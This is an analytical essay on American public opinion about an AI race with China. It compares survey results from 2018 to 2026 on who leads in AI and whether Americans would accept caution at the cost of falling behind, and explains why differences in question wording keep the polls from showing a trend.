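Zhang (2021), in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the field for a handbook on AI governance. The chapter cites the 2019 report on which products people think use AI, whom they trust to build it and whether they think automation will destroy jobs. It leaves out the ratings of the US and China and the arms-race experiment, and its passage on autonomous weapons relies on Horowitz's experiments. These omissions may reflect the chapter's scope rather than doubts about the China results, since it covers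 many countries and concentrates on four uses of AI.

The clearest use of a China item is a comparison of the public with AI researchers. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In autumn 2019, 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Like the public in 2018, they rated 13 governance challenges from 0 to 3. Researchers gave the US–China item an average of 1.77, compared with the public's 2.52. It was by far the researchers' lowest rating, as most of their other averages were around 2.5.

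Some of the apparent sharp disagreement about the arms race may come from the wording. The public rated preventing the "escalation of a U.S.-China AI arms race", with a description that mentioned nuclear weapons. The researchers' item was about reducing risks from "US-China competition over AI", which sounds milder. Zhang and colleagues also suggested that researchers may believe in the risks but doubt that careful management by companies and governments would help. Where researchers studied as undergraduates may matter too. Those who studied in China averaged 2.26, compared with 1.90 for the US and 1.59 for Europe, though the difference between China and the US was not statistically significant.

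The researchers also distinguished between kinds of military work. Of those surveyed, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. The investment statement in the 2018 survey covered all military AI, so it could not show whether the public made the same distinction.

Other scholars have cited the survey as background. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered voters about 18 risks, including an AI arms race. They cited Zhang and Dafoe's later paper as a previous survey that had covered only the public, not for anything it found about China. Judging from these examples, scholars seem to have cited the survey's China questions rarely, though a full count of citations might turn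 up more uses. These examples also show no sign that the questions influenced policy.

### Does talk of a race feed the race?

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that calling AI development a race could help to start one. Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding worried similarly about exaggerating China's strength. If Americans believe they are losing, they may support faster development and looser rules. Chinese leaders may then do the same, which would seem to confirm Americans' fears. By this reasoning the 2018 survey added to the problem, since all 2,000 respondents were told that analysts thought a race was beginning.

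Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give three reasons against racing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The US might lose. War could also become more likely, because neither side can count the other's AI as it counts missiles, and each might fear that a sudden breakthrough would leave it defenceless. Developers in a hurry would also have less time to make sure that very capable systems do what people want, so humans could lose control of AI whichever country was ahead.

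Rendall and colleagues don't think China is obviously racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), but they think it might start if the race narrative takes hold. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's more recent conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

People who want the US to stay ahead in AI worry about what a hostile government could do with a large lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last indefinitely. Some analysts also fear that it could find and destroy a rival's missile submarines, leaving that country without a nuclear deterrent. If these fears are right, a country that holds back is relying on its rival to do the same, and it may have no good way to check. Aschenbrenner also thought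 a lead would help with safety, because the US could give up part of it to spend more time making AI safe, and could negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would not attack before the US succeeded, and that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. They also doubt that the current US government would use a lead to make AI safer. This last doubt seems the most serious, because a government with a lead can slow down, but its fear of losing the lead is a reason not to.

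Politicians and companies often use the security argument to oppose regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes Vice President Vance warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and OpenAI warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri accepts that AI raises real security problems but argues that leads are too short-lived to justify giving up safety rules. According to the 2025 AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford, the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But a narrow gap can also support the opposite conclusion, since a country with a small lead can't slow down for long without losing it.

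This disagreement became a political issue in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea, as Landymore reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). President Trump opposed a slowdown over concerns that China would gain an advantage, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

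The 2018 survey supports one part of the critics' argument, because respondents rated Chinese research slightly higher than American research although the US was well ahead at the time. It doesn't show that such beliefs make people want to race. The public data could be used for a rough check of whether, among the 1,012 people who rated China, those who rated it highest also wanted more military investment.

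### Do Americans now think China is ahead?

In June 2026, 36% of Americans said that China was more advanced in developing AI and 12% said the US was, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Another 18% called the two equally advanced, and 33% were not sure.

The 12% were right, judging by the performance of the best models. In mid-November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked three American models highest, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. The best openly available Chinese models were some months behind.

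Pew's question was broader than that, though, and someone thinking of factory robots or surveillance cameras might have had good reason to name China. The Chinese company DeepSeek had also released a chatbot in January 2025 that became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores, as RAND noted in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025).

Americans may also have noticed a real change and overestimated it. In 2018 Ding estimated China's overall AI capability at about half of America's. By early 2025 the gap between the two countries' best models was about 2%. These figures measure different things, but China had clearly become a closer competitor.

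If belief in Chinese strength makes people want to race, the groups most likely to think China is ahead should also care most about American leadership. Pew Research Center's figures show the reverse:

| Group | Said China is more advanced | Said US leadership is extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans and leaners | 30% | 54% |
| Democrats and leaners | 43% | 34% |
| Men | 31% | 50% |
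| Women | 41% | 36% |

This is only weak evidence against the critics. Within each group, the people who think China is ahead could still be the ones who care most about leading. Party loyalty could also explain part of the pattern, since Republicans may support a Republican president's goal of AI dominance and be reluctant to say the country is behind while their party holds the presidency.

### How much do they care about leading?

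In Pew's poll, 43% of respondents said it was extremely or very important for the US to be the world leader in AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Among adults under 30, 26% chose one of the top two answers, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over.

RAND's results from spring 2025 sound stronger. RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), and 72% gave at least a 6. The same share gave at least a 6 when asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader. RAND concluded that the public agrees AI is a competition the US must win.

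That conclusion depends heavily on the cutoff. RAND's published distribution for US leadership implies that 56% gave at least an 8, and only 37% gave a 10. A 6 is one point above the middle of the scale, and someone who chose it might well have told Pew that leadership was "somewhat important". Only about 15% gave a rating below 5, which shows that few Americans are indifferent, but RAND's figures don't show that most regard AI as a contest the country has to win.

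RAND also found that people more familiar with AI cared more about US leadership, even after it adjusted for sex, education and age, but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. It inferred that support for US leadership has more to do with the technology's opportunities, and that worry about China reflects rivalry in general rather than fear of AI. This is plausible, though the survey had no question about people's reasons.

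Neither Pew nor RAND asked people to weigh leadership against anything else. A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, gives a better idea of priorities. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast in the US, and 8% said too slowly. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, and the margin of error was 2.9 points.

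About eight in ten respondents thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly under half said so of competing with China, which also ranked below the environment and economic growth, as Fortune reported. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give competition a high priority. Respondents could call both human control and competition very important, so the poll doesn't show which they would choose if the two conflicted.

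### What if they have to choose?

Several pollsters have asked people to choose between caution and staying ahead. Swartz (2026) reported a poll by the company Change Research in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Balara (2025) reported a Fox News poll in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, and TIME covered an earlier one by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for caution. Goddard (2026) briefly summarized Politico's poll in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.

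| Poll | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024, in TIME | A "careful controlled approach", or moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose care |
| Fox News, December 2025, in Balara | Careful development to manage risks to the US, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 registered voters chose care, 2 in 10 speed |
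| Change Research, April 2026, in Swartz | Whether to regulate more strictly even if the US might lose its lead to China | A majority of 2,702 registered voters chose stricter regulation |
| Politico, September 2026, in Goddard | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Adults were split |

The largest majorities came from questions that made caution easy to choose. The AI Policy Institute described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which gave people worried about China a reason to choose it. Fox described its careful option as managing risks to the US and mentioned no downside. Change Research mentioned a downside, the possible loss of the American lead, and still found a majority for stricter rules.

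Politico's question was harder because it asked people to accept both a slowdown and the risk of falling behind. The public was split, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Goddard noted that Trump voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead. But the threat of falling behind may not be what divided people. Landymore reported on what appears to be the same poll, of more than 2,000 adults, in which 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to pause development outright, rather than keep building it for its potential benefits. On that question too, 58% of Kamala Harris voters wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters.

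### Why the polls don't form a trend

Comparing these results with those from 2018 does not show that Americans have turned against racing, because the 2018 respondents rated investment and cooperation separately and could agree with both. About half of them supported more military investment, while only two in ten chose speed in the Fox poll.

About half of the control group agreed with each statement and the two answers were almost unrelated, so roughly a quarter of people would have agreed with both statements, a quarter with investment alone, a quarter with cooperation alone and a quarter with neither. If a pollster had made them choose one policy, the people who supported both or neither would have had to pick a side, and support for investment could have been anywhere from about 25% to 75% without anyone changing their mind. The Fox result is just outside that range, but it concerns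 how fast to develop AI in general, and a person can want both careful development and a larger military AI budget.

Beliefs about who is ahead have a similar problem, because YouGov's respondents each rated one country, while Pew asked everyone to compare the two. The 2018 Brookings poll, in which 15% named China as the leader, is a closer match, but its list also included Japan and other countries. Some people who chose Japan would presumably have picked China over the US if limited to those two. The rise from 15% to 36% probably reflects a real change in opinion, but the size of that change is unknown.

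The samples differ too. YouGov's respondents in 2018 had volunteered for its panel, AP-NORC uses a panel recruited by random sampling, and the Fox and Change Research polls covered only registered voters. These differences probably matter less than the wording of the questions.

To measure a trend, researchers would have to ask a similar sample the 2018 questions again, word for word. They would also need to keep the introduction about an arms race, even though it may influence the answers, because otherwise they couldn't tell a change in opinion from the effect of removing it. They could show it to only half the new sample, which would also test whether reading about an arms race makes people more likely to support one.
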